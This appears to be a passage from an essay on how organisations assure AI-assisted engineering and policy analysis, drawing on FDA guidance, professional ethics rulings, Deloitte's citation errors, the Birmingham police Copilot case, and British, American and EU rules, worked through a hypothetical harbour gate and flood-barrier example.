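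The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask how the developers chose and labelled their data, how they trained the model, how well it performed (with confidence intervals) and what its limitations are. The test data must be independent of the development data, for example because they come from a different clinical trial. If people will work with the model's output, the company should test them together with the model. This requirement is valuable because doctors who use an AI system often do worse than the system alone.

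The FDA doesn't set a pass mark for any of this. It encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff before they start. If the evidence is too weak, a company can bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of these works, it has to reject or revise the context of use.

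The FDA hasn't finalised the guidance, and even a final version would only be a recommendation. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft at the end of June 2026, and no final version appeared among the 2026 entries in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* up to early October. The main ideas remain current, though. *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (FDA, 2026) lists ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released jointly in January 2026, including a clear context of use and a risk-based approach. In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency's drug centre also planned guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The timing is uncertain, since *The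 FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had raised doubts about how quickly the agency's AI strategy would proceed.

### Applying the steps to the gate

The authority might first ask whether the gate will carry the load from six metres of water on one side and two on the other. In the simplest context of use, the AI system designs the gate, and the system's own stress analysis is the only evidence that the design is strong enough. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.

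The authority would probably get stuck at the fourth step. It would have to describe a general-purpose language model's training data, which the provider is unlikely to disclose in full. It would also have to show that its test designs were new to the model, but some might have appeared in a textbook used in training.

The most practical remedy is to reduce the system's influence on the decision. If an independent engineer recalculates the stresses and a laboratory load-tests a section of the gate, the decision depends little on the system's analysis, and the model risk falls to medium. Most of the remaining work is to show that the recalculation and the load test are good enough.

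The same document can have a different influence on each question, so the authority should rate them separately:

| Question | Other evidence | Influence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the gate carry the specified load? | Recalculation and load test | Low | Flood |
| Does the specification include every important load? | None, if the system wrote it | High | Flood |
| Is this the cheapest gate that would do the job? | None | High | Wasted money |

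The second row is the dangerous one because an authority that had paid for the recalculation and the load test might rate the whole document as medium risk, although neither check would reveal that the system had left out breaking waves. The specification's risk does not fall until someone who knows the harbour has reviewed it.

The draft guidance doesn't apply to AI used to discover drugs, presumably because any promising molecule has to go through trials however the company found it. Similarly, an AI system that only proposes gates needs little credibility if engineers will test whatever it proposes. It needs much more when its output is part of the evidence that a gate is safe.

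The FDA also asks companies to plan for changes over a model's life, with regular monitoring and set conditions for retesting. Such a plan matters a great deal for a system that signals when the duty officer should close the gate, because she will depend on new outputs for years. A finished gate design has little need for one, since the design stays the same when the provider updates the system.

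FDA officials also review a drug company's plan. The company's staff may be tempted to rate a model's influence as low to save work, but the officials can disagree. If the coastal authority wrote its own plan, carried it out and judged the results, nobody could object, so it would need an outside reviewer with the power to reject its rating of a model's influence.

### An ethics case on AI in engineering

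The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, publishes opinions on engineers' conduct. One of these, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A's mentor, who used to review drafts, had just retired. Engineer A turned to AI tools for both the report and the designs, and the AI drafting software was new to the market.

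Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. Engineer A gave the designs only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client then found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The Board considered three questions:

1. *Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check?* Partly. The checking was good enough, but Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and hadn't documented the technical sources.
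2. *Was it ethical to use AI for the designs, given a review "at a high level"?* Using the tools wasn't unethical in itself. But Engineer A had failed to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the documents, and that was unethical.
3. *Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI?* No, unless the contract required it, although the Board favours disclosure when AI plays a substantial part.

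The Board compares using AI to supervising an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the output, understand it, and accept it only when satisfied that it meets professional standards. The Board took a similar view of older technology. It allowed engineers to seal drawings made under their direction and control with computer-aided design systems. But it found it unethical for an engineer to offer design services in an unfamiliar field using a CD-ROM advertised as letting even someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking.

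It is less clear what Engineer A should have done differently. The Board criticises the shallow review, which a full recalculation could have corrected. But it also quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which requires an engineer to take an active part from conception to completion and doesn't accept a review of finished documents by someone who wasn't involved in the design. On a strict reading, even a perfect check of a finished AI design would not meet this definition. The Board's verdict on the report suggests a milder reading, because it accepted that Engineer A had exercised direction and control by supplying the information, prompting the software and then checking the draft.

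Early involvement makes some errors easier to catch. A missing safety feature leaves nothing on the drawing for a reviewer to question. If the chief engineer lists the loads and necessary parts before she sees the AI system's gate design, she can check the drawing against her list and notice that the gate has no latches.

The comparison with an intern has limits. After a year with an intern, a supervisor knows roughly which tasks need the closest attention. An engineer has less reason to expect past experience with an AI system to apply, because its errors can be hard to predict and the provider can replace it.

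### Reproducing the output without AI

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, is more specific. It requires licensees who use AI to keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data they put in, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They should already be competent in the type of work and keep records of inputs, outputs and calculations. They should also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer with only the sort of second-hand knowledge that Lackey describes couldn't answer them.

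This comes close to requiring decision-makers to confirm an output personally, but the board requires only the *ability* to reproduce it. Being able to recalculate the stresses shows that an engineer is competent, but she learns nothing about this gate unless she does the calculation. The guidelines partly address this by telling licensees to review and validate AI outputs regularly, but they don't specify how thoroughly.

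It's also unclear what counts as reproducing a design. Ten good engineers would probably draw ten different gates for the same harbour, so the chief engineer can't be expected to come up with the AI system's gate herself. The board more likely means that she should be able to reproduce the calculations showing that the gate is strong enough. She could use conventional software for that, since the guidelines rule out only AI programs, but she would have to know which of her programs contain AI. *Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026) reports that vendors are rapidly adding AI to engineering software.

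The institute, linked to the American Council of Engineering Companies, interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, consultancies, the insurance and legal professions, and licensing authorities. They broadly agreed that engineers remain responsible for work done with AI. Those speaking from the licensing side wanted engineers to stay involved throughout and to know enough to evaluate AI-assisted analyses independently before certifying them. This requirement is weaker than North Carolina's, because an engineer may be able to evaluate a design by testing it without being able to reproduce the analysis behind it.

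The ACEC Research Institute also concludes that reliability depends on the organisation as well as the software. Firms with experienced engineers, good data and strict quality checks were more confident about adopting AI than firms that relied mainly on the technology. The conclusion is plausible, but the interviews provide no error rates to show whether the more confident firms were also more accurate. The argument that firms worry too much about which model to choose and too little about their own data came from vendors and consultants, who may have an interest in the answer.

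One infrastructure owner told the institute that they didn't care whether a firm used AI, only whether the answer was right. But owners often can't tell whether an answer is right. Engineer A's client happened to notice the missing safety features, but a coastal authority might not notice that a gate was too weak until a storm broke it.

### When the engineer can't reproduce the design

Suppose the AI system proposes a gate made of thousands of thin steel members in an irregular lattice, much lighter than a conventional gate. Nobody could check all the members by hand, but the risk-graded approach does not require it. A second firm could analyse the lattice with a conventional finite element program, and a laboratory could load-test a full-size section. If both results were good, the authority could accept the gate without giving much weight to the AI system's own analysis.

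The chief engineer might satisfy North Carolina's rule as well, if she could run the conventional program and understand its results. If she couldn't, she shouldn't seal the design, even though the evidence for the gate would be just as strong. The sensible solution is for an engineer with that skill to take responsible charge of the design.

The conflict is sharper for surge forecasts. Suppose an AI model predicts ordinary winter surges at the harbour more accurately than any physics-based model. The duty officer can't reproduce its forecasts without AI, because a physics-based model would give different and usually worse ones. If a rule like North Carolina's applied to her, she would have to use the physics-based forecast. Under the risk-graded approach, she could use the AI forecast once comparisons with the tide gauge had established its credibility. North Carolina's guidelines cover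 only engineering and surveying, so this is an argument against extending the rule to forecasting.

But a good record doesn't show whether this particular gate is one of the failures, and an engineer who recalculates the stresses has a good chance of finding out. So where an engineer can reproduce the calculation and failure would be disastrous, the authority has good reason to insist on that check, however good the system's record.

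### How much review is enough

Drug manufacturers have to satisfy both kinds of rule. On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea after inspecting its plant in Livonia. According to Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, Purolea had used AI agents to write product specifications, operating procedures and production records, and its quality unit hadn't checked them. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA had cited a manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations. When investigators asked about certain legal requirements the company had not met, staff said they hadn't known of them because the AI agent hadn't mentioned them.

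The FDA told a company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks how much review this requires, and whether people may review less as the evidence for a tool's reliability grows. If the rules don't settle this, quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have little incentive to review less, even when a tool has an excellent record.

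Based on the gate figures, less review seems justifiable for a very reliable system, but only if the possible harm is small enough. For example, the authority might know that 99.9% of the system's gate designs are sound and still be able to buy the independent analysis for £0.1 million.

| Losses counted | Value without the analysis (£ million) | Value with it (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's only | 1.90 | 1.79 |
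| The authority's and the households' | 1.00 | 1.70 |

An authority would skip the analysis if it considered only its own losses, but would pay for it if it included its neighbours' losses. Applying the FDA's idea of decision consequence leads to the right decision here, provided that whoever rates the consequence counts everyone who could be harmed. Few authorities will be able to skip the analysis on these grounds, because showing that a system fails so rarely would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

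### What one engineer can't see

An engineer takes responsible charge of a particular project, but a general-purpose AI system may make the same mistake on many projects. Suppose 40 engineers each use the system to design ten gates a year, and it leaves out the latches in one of every hundred designs. Each engineer has about a 90% chance of going a year without seeing this fault, and may reasonably conclude that the system handles latches well. Together, the 40 would see it four times a year on average. A firm or professional body that collected their reports could warn everyone. North Carolina already requires detailed records, but their stated purpose is to show that a licensee was in responsible charge, and the guidelines don't call for combining them.

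The risk-graded approach is also hard to apply to general-purpose systems, because its second step requires a defined context of use. An engineer might ask the same system about wave loads and weld inspections, and a firm can't write a credibility plan for every question. The firm could instead approve a few narrow uses that it has tested, and require someone to confirm every other output by other means.

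Even an engineer in full responsible charge relies on confirmation by others. North Carolina's board tells licensees to give AI systems only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. The six-metre water depth in the gate's specification comes from a forecast of a 1-in-200-year surge. The chief engineer can't verify that forecast in any strong sense, but she can confirm that she copied the figure correctly, ask which tide records the oceanographer used, and find out who reviewed the method. She can then take responsibility under her seal for the gate's strength at that depth, but someone else has to answer for the forecast.

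## Policy practice: analysis, evidence and accountability

The chief engineer's seal doesn't cover the damage analysis either, although the authority will use that analysis to decide whether a barrier is worth building. The same AI system wrote it, but nobody can check it with a load test, and no single person is competent to judge all of it.

A flood damage analysis contains several kinds of claim, while a gate design mostly involves claims about what steel can bear. A surveyor can check whether 9,000 homes lie below the flood level. The claim that a barrier would save those homes is causal. Like the forecasts about insurance premiums, it depends on a comparison that nobody can fully observe. Whether saving the homes is worth £150 million of public money is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle.

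More people also have a right to object to a policy analysis than to an engineering calculation. An engineer doesn't have to persuade the town that her stress formula is right, but the people who would pay for the barrier, or lose a mooring to it, are entitled to hear the reasons for it and dispute them. They may know things that the authority doesn't, and they can't point out what an analysis has missed if they can't follow it.

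### The parts of a damage analysis

Suppose the system recommends building the barrier. The authority can divide the analysis into five parts and ask what would make each one adequate:

| Part | In the damage analysis | What adequacy requires | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A survey of flood damage in another town | It exists and contains the figure | Anyone with a copy |
| Summary | "A flooded home suffers £100,000 of damage" | It keeps every condition that affects the decision | Someone who has read the whole survey |
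| Causal estimate | The barrier would prevent £900 million of damage in a severe flood | It rests on a fair comparison with what would happen otherwise | A flood specialist and an economist |
| Assumption | Future savings lose 1.5% of their value each year | The analysis states it and shows what changing it would do | Whoever has the authority to choose it |
| Recommendation | Build the barrier | It follows from the rest, and the analysis says whose losses count | Elected members, after residents have had a chance to object |

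The parts affect one another through the arithmetic. The system multiplies 9,000 homes by £100,000 and gets £900 million. With a 1 in 200 chance of such a flood each year, the expected damage is £4.5 million a year. The barrier would cost £150 million and last 100 years. To compare a cost now with savings spread over a century, economists *discount* the savings, counting each year's for slightly less than the year before's. If the barrier saves *A* a year for *n* years and the discount rate is *r*, the savings are worth

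$$V = A\,\frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

At a rate of 1.5%, this comes to about £232 million and the authority should build, but at 3.5% it comes to about £124 million and the authority shouldn't. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how much to spend now on people who will live in the town in eighty years. If the system picks 1.5% without comment, that choice replaces the authority's own judgement, much as a developer's choice of error penalties for a classifier replaces the judgement of its users.

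A poor summary can do as much harm. Suppose the survey found £100,000 of damage only in homes flooded more than a metre deep, and £40,000 in the others. If 3,000 of the 9,000 homes would flood that deeply, the total falls from £900 million to £540 million. The savings are then worth about £139 million even at the lower rate, and the barrier no longer pays for itself. An official who checked only that the survey exists and contains the £100,000 figure would have missed the error.

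Comparing the text with its sources isn't enough to check the causal estimate. If a quarter of the flooding would come from the river behind the barrier, the barrier can't prevent that part. If the barrier encourages people to build more homes on low ground, a later flood that gets past it will do more harm. The estimate could leave out both effects even if all the sources were accurate.

The authority can also ask the system for the point at which its recommendation would change. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the barrier is worth building if a flood would do more than about £581 million of damage. At 3.5%, the threshold is about £1.08 billion. People who disagree about the rate can see how much their disagreement matters, and reviewers can see that an error of a few dozen homes wouldn't change the recommendation.

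Summaries of public comments need particular care because they can represent most residents accurately and still omit the most important objection. Suppose 2,000 residents write to the authority about the barrier and an AI system sorts their replies into themes. An official could compare a random sample of 149 replies with the system's labels. If she found no mistakes, she could be 95% confident, as with the gate designs, that the error rate is below 2%. But if only four residents mentioned the silt that builds up against the sill, and the system left silt out of its summary, there would be about a 73% chance that her sample included none of their replies.

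### Invented sources in an Australian review

The two failures below are well documented, but they don't show how often AI-assisted policy work goes wrong, because journalists had no similar reason to write about reports with correct footnotes.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise benefit claimants who miss obligations such as looking for work. Deloitte had to compare the system's computer code with the law and the department's policy, and delivered its final report in July 2025. In August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four academic references in the report that appeared to be wrong.

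Deloitte (2025) said in a letter to the Department of Finance that its team had used AI in two ways. The department had agreed to the first, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code, after Deloitte set out its risks and how to reduce them. The second came just before the report was issued, when the team used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform for what it called publishing tasks. It used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources that the team supplied. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

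Reformatting a citation only rearranges what is already there, but completing one may require a date or page number that nobody has supplied, and a language model can easily invent a plausible one. The failure happened even though the team's training had stressed checking outputs against source materials. In the letter, Deloitte describes a risk assessment for the code analysis but none for the citations, perhaps because formatting footnotes seems harmless.

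The errors went beyond footnotes. Fortune (2025) reported that the corrected version removed made-up quotations attributed to a federal court judge and references to reports that didn't exist. Anyone could have caught the made-up quotations by searching the judgment for them. Deloitte's team could have caught any invented source by comparing the finished citations with the list it had given the AI tool. The department could have checked a sample of the citations before it published the report. Instead, an outside academic spotted the errors.

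Deloitte maintained that the corrections affected none of its findings or recommendations. That may be true, because the main evidence was the code, which false footnotes don't affect. But the department had paid for an *assurance* review, which is useful only if the reviewers checked things carefully. A reader who found an invented judge's quotation had good reason to wonder whether they had been careful with the parts that outsiders couldn't check.

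The department first replaced Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with a version dated 26 September, which it described in a notice as fixing a small number of references and footnotes. On 3 February 2026 it replaced the report again "to address identified corrections". It didn't specify what they were, so they may have had nothing to do with AI.

### A football match that never took place

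In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, recommended that no away fans attend a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police later gave the group a report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which never took place. An officer had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

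The order of events doesn't support the conclusion that an AI error got the fans banned. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), England's chief inspector of constabulary, reconstructed that order from about 200 documents and 20 interviews. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* gave the Home Secretary his preliminary views. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, adds some details.

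| October 2025 | What the police gave the group | Accuracy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Oral briefing | Broadly accurate | The chair asked for a clearer rationale |
| 10th | Letter | False or exaggerated claims, some from an AI search | The group met again |
| 16th | Oral briefing | Didn't repeat the letter's errors | The group advised against admitting away fans |
| 24th | Written report | Repeated earlier errors and added more, including the match | The group considered the question afresh |

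On 16 October, therefore, the group can't have relied on the false match. It did have the letter by then, which included some claims from an AI search. Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

The claim that mattered most was that Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous. The police based it on disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played there. According to Cooke, the disorder was significant, and some Maccabi fans did target Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but the police report exaggerated what had happened:

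- The police wrote that fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.
- They wrote that fans had committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. An official Dutch report mentioned one assault on one driver.
- They wrote that several officers had suffered injuries. Dutch police knew of one, who had lost some hearing.
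- They wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

Most of these errors are failures of summary. A single incident was described as a pattern, and in the canal case the victim's side was described as the culprits. The Home Affairs Committee found that some key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but people also introduced errors. The chief constable called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Both Cooke and the committee blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. An AI search is risky for someone with this bias because its answer may support the belief and look like independent evidence.

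Several people could have caught the errors. Anyone could have looked up the supposed match in a fixture list in about a minute. An officer could have compared each sentence about Amsterdam with the official Dutch reports, which the force had already used in its planning. The force also had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had bypassed it. The advisory group could also have questioned the police. The committee thought the group should have, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record, but accepted that it wouldn't want to second-guess its partners. This was another case of the problem with Hardwig's chain of experts, in which each person assumes that someone else has good reasons.

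None of this shows that the ban was wrong. The committee agreed that the match was high-risk, and the police had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves". But if the main danger is to the visiting fans, the authorities have to protect them, and might do so without banning them. The police gave the group a distorted reason for the ban, which made it harder to weigh the alternatives.

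People affected by the decision might have challenged that reason. The police spoke to regional and national representatives of the Jewish community but didn't consult local ones until after recommending the ban. The committee concluded that this limited the force's access to information that could have cast doubt on its view of the fans. The police owed those residents consultation in any case, but it would also have been a check on the analysis.

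The force then couldn't explain where its evidence had come from. In December the chief constable told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, which an officer had used without authorisation, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. The committee and the inspectors also couldn't establish what Dutch police had said in a video meeting with the force, because nobody had recorded it and the officer who took notes had thrown them away. If the report had listed a source for each claim, including any AI tool, the chief constable could have answered correctly in December.

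### British rules for government analysis

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British government's guidance on analytical quality assurance, the work of making sure that analysis is fit for its purpose. It wasn't written for Australian departments or for police intelligence, but it addresses much of what went wrong in both cases. It requires some assurance of every analysis, in proportion to the risk and complexity, and divides responsibility among four roles:

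- The *commissioner* asks for the analysis, explains what it is for, and should understand and respect its limits.
- The *analyst* plans and carries out the work, including the first round of checks.
- The *assurer* reviews those checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors.
- The *approver* examines the evidence from both and signs off the work.

On a small job one person may take several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer. Each role must also have one person who is accountable for it, so having two AI systems check each other doesn't satisfy the rule unless a named person is accountable for the assurance.

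Analysts should keep a log of assumptions. The entry for the harbour discount rate, for example, would state the rate (1.5%), when and why it was chosen, who approved it, and that raising it to 3.5% would reverse the recommendation. The log makes the value judgement visible and shows residents whom to challenge. It doesn't make the judgement correct, and an AI system could fill in plausible reasons for every entry, so the person who signs the log has to understand how each entry affects the result.

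Under the guidance, when officials have to act before the checks are complete, analysts should deal with the largest risks first and tell the commissioner what remains. An *assurance statement* records the checks done and the known limitations. For the damage analysis, it might record that someone had traced every figure to its source but nobody had reviewed the causal estimate. A minister with an hour to decide would at least know which part of the analysis was unchecked.

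The Government Analysis Function holds the commissioning department accountable for meeting the requirements even when third parties do the work. Under such a rule, the Australian department would have needed evidence that someone independent of the Deloitte analysts who wrote the report had checked it. That person could still have worked for Deloitte, so the rule alone wouldn't guarantee that anyone checked the sources cited in the footnotes.

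A well-organised process can miss serious errors even when no AI is involved. England's Department for Education made a mistake in its 2024–25 school funding allocations that its quality assurance failed to catch, and it published an independent review of the failure. Another department trains its staff on a deliberately sabotaged model, much as a manager could plant faults in gate designs to test the people reviewing them.

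For AI and other opaque models, the guidance puts more emphasis on the design of the analysis and on having specialists validate the outputs. It recommends testing pre-trained models, for example against known correct answers, and checking regularly that a model still behaves as expected. This advice suits a system that predicts flood damage from data about homes better than it suits a chatbot, because officials may not think of themselves as using a model when a chatbot writes the summary, chooses the assumptions or formats the footnotes.

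*Using AI*, a web page for British government analysts, comes closer to that situation. It tells them to check all work done with AI and to disclose which tasks they used it for. It also suggests avoiding language models for unfamiliar tasks, because an analyst may not be able to tell whether the output is accurate. This is sensible, but it limits AI to work that analysts could already do or at least judge. The advice would therefore discourage an official from using a language model to estimate damages because she has no economist.

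### American and European rules on AI in public decisions

A memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which American federal agencies follow, defines an AI use as *high-impact* if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees that decision. The FDA similarly considers both a model's influence on a decision and the decision's consequences. If a federal agency decided on a flood barrier mainly because of an AI system's damage analysis, that use would probably be high-impact.

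FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, for such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm and train the people who work with it. They also need a fail-safe, a way for people to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. An agency that can't see inside a system can test it by asking it questions and examining the answers. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop the use, though officials can grant waivers and small pilot projects are exempt.

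Compliance around the deadline was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, hadn't published updated inventories when FedScoop reported. Even a completed form is evidence only that someone reported a test, and the test may have been inadequate.

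Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their AI uses. The Department of Energy changed two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The change may well be correct, because staff mostly use an office assistant for routine work. But the same kind of tool can also supply a fact for a safety decision, and an inventory that lists tools won't show when that happens. In Birmingham, Copilot's output was only one source among many, so a police force under similar rules could have argued that it was never a *principal* basis for any decision.

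Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act defines high-risk systems largely by their intended use, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so a general-purpose chatbot that drafts a damage analysis would probably fall outside the definition.

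Being able to override an AI output is of little use to someone who has no reason to think it is wrong. The officers in Birmingham could have disregarded Copilot's output, as could everyone who later read their report. But they lacked a fixture list, a careful reading of the Dutch reports, or a colleague responsible for asking for either.
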